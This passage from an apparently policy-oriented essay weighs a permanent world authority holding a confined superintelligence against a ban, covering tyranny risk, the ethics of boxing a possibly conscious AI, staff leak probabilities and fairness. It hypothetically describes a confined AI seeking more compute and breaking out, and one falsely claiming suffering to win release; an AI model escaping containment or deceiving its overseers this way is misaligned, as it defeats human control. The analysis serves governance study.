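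Tyranny and extinction could both be real dangers, so the choice depends on their size. Suppose people consider a lasting tyranny half as bad as extinction. If a permanent world authority carried Caplan's 25% risk of tyranny, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 12.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 25% is about 0.03% a year, so ten years of such an authority would add a risk of about 0.3%. The yearly risk is probably much higher than that average just after somebody builds a superintelligence. The calculation still favours an authority that has to end and whose members remain separate countries.

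A ban also has this problem, because it needs many of the same inspectors and powers. But whoever seized them could do much less with them, since there would be no superintelligence to consult. Bostrom's single-company version has the problem too, because a government has to suppress the company's rivals.

### Is it wrong to confine a mind?

A boxed AI might have interests of its own. In his paper on open investment, Bostrom imagines a company explaining to investors that it gave up billions of dollars because it thought there was a 40% chance that its models were conscious or mattered morally for another reason. He uses this to show why some AI companies stay private, but an authority would find it just as hard to justify such a sacrifice to taxpayers.

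Tegmark considers several ways to make his "enslaved god" scenario less troubling. People could try to build an AI without consciousness, so that confining it would harm no one. But nobody knows how to verify that an AI isn't conscious, and if an unconscious one ever replaced humanity, there might be no experience left in the universe. They could instead give a conscious AI a rich virtual world to enjoy in return for spending some of its time on human problems. Tegmark points out that it might then want more computing power for that world, which would give it a reason to break out.

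Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) conclude in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that there is a moderately strong tension, because many safety measures would be wrong if used on humans. They want researchers to look for measures that serve both safety and welfare. Some companies have started with cheap ones. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them.

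Even these steps could conflict with keeping an AI confined. A preserved copy is another target for thieves. An off switch that permanently destroys the system would guard against leaks, but using it might amount to killing the AI. The AI's claim that it was suffering would not settle whether it was, because an AI that wanted to leave would have a reason to say so.

Confinement is easier to defend as quarantine than as punishment. Governments isolate people with dangerous infections even when those people have done nothing wrong, but they are expected to use the mildest measures that work, review each case and end the isolation when the danger passes. An authority could do the same for an AI by appointing an independent advocate for it, avoiding treatment that might cause suffering without improving security, and setting dates for review. Permanent confinement would not meet these standards,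 because it would continue even if evidence showed that the danger had passed.

Critics can reasonably reply that nobody has to create an AI with interests of its own. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at, or knowingly risks, creating artificial consciousness. A ban on superintelligence would avoid the problem for the most powerful systems, though weaker ones might also have interests.

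### Why fairness affects security

People who think an arrangement is unjust have a reason to evade or betray it. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it thought it unfair that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons. An authority that kept the only superintelligence would ask for a larger sacrifice, and its opponents would include some of its own citizens and staff.

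Suppose 200 people have access to the system, and each has a one in 10,000 chance every year of leaking it out of conviction. The chance of at least one leak is about 2% a year. If resentment raises each person's chance to one in 2,000, the annual chance of a leak rises to 9.5%, and confinement is very unlikely to last fifty years. Better guards would help, and so would giving the staff fewer reasons to object.

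A ban has an advantage because the same rule applies to everyone. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the call for a prohibition, as did five Nobel laureates and a former Irish president, Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The same people would be unlikely to agree on which government should own the only superintelligence. Centre for International Law, NUS's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes an essay in which the lawyer Jon Truby asks who could legitimately speak for humanity in negotiations with such an AI. An authority that kept a superintelligence confined would be speaking for humanity in this way every day, without anyone having settled that question.

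Sharing the benefits would win some support. Bostrom notes that people who feel left out may turn against a private AI company, so its directors have a business reason to offer some tools free or at cost. MAGIC would share its discoveries with all its members. But a country that receives medicines but has no vote still depends on the owner's goodwill, and its government may prefer a weaker AI of its own.

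The authority could make its most convincing offer before it had built anything. At that stage, the leading country is still unsure of winning and needs other countries' chips, money and restraint, so it has a reason to give them real votes and working off-switches. Once it has a superintelligence, the other countries can still ask for these but have no leverage to get them.
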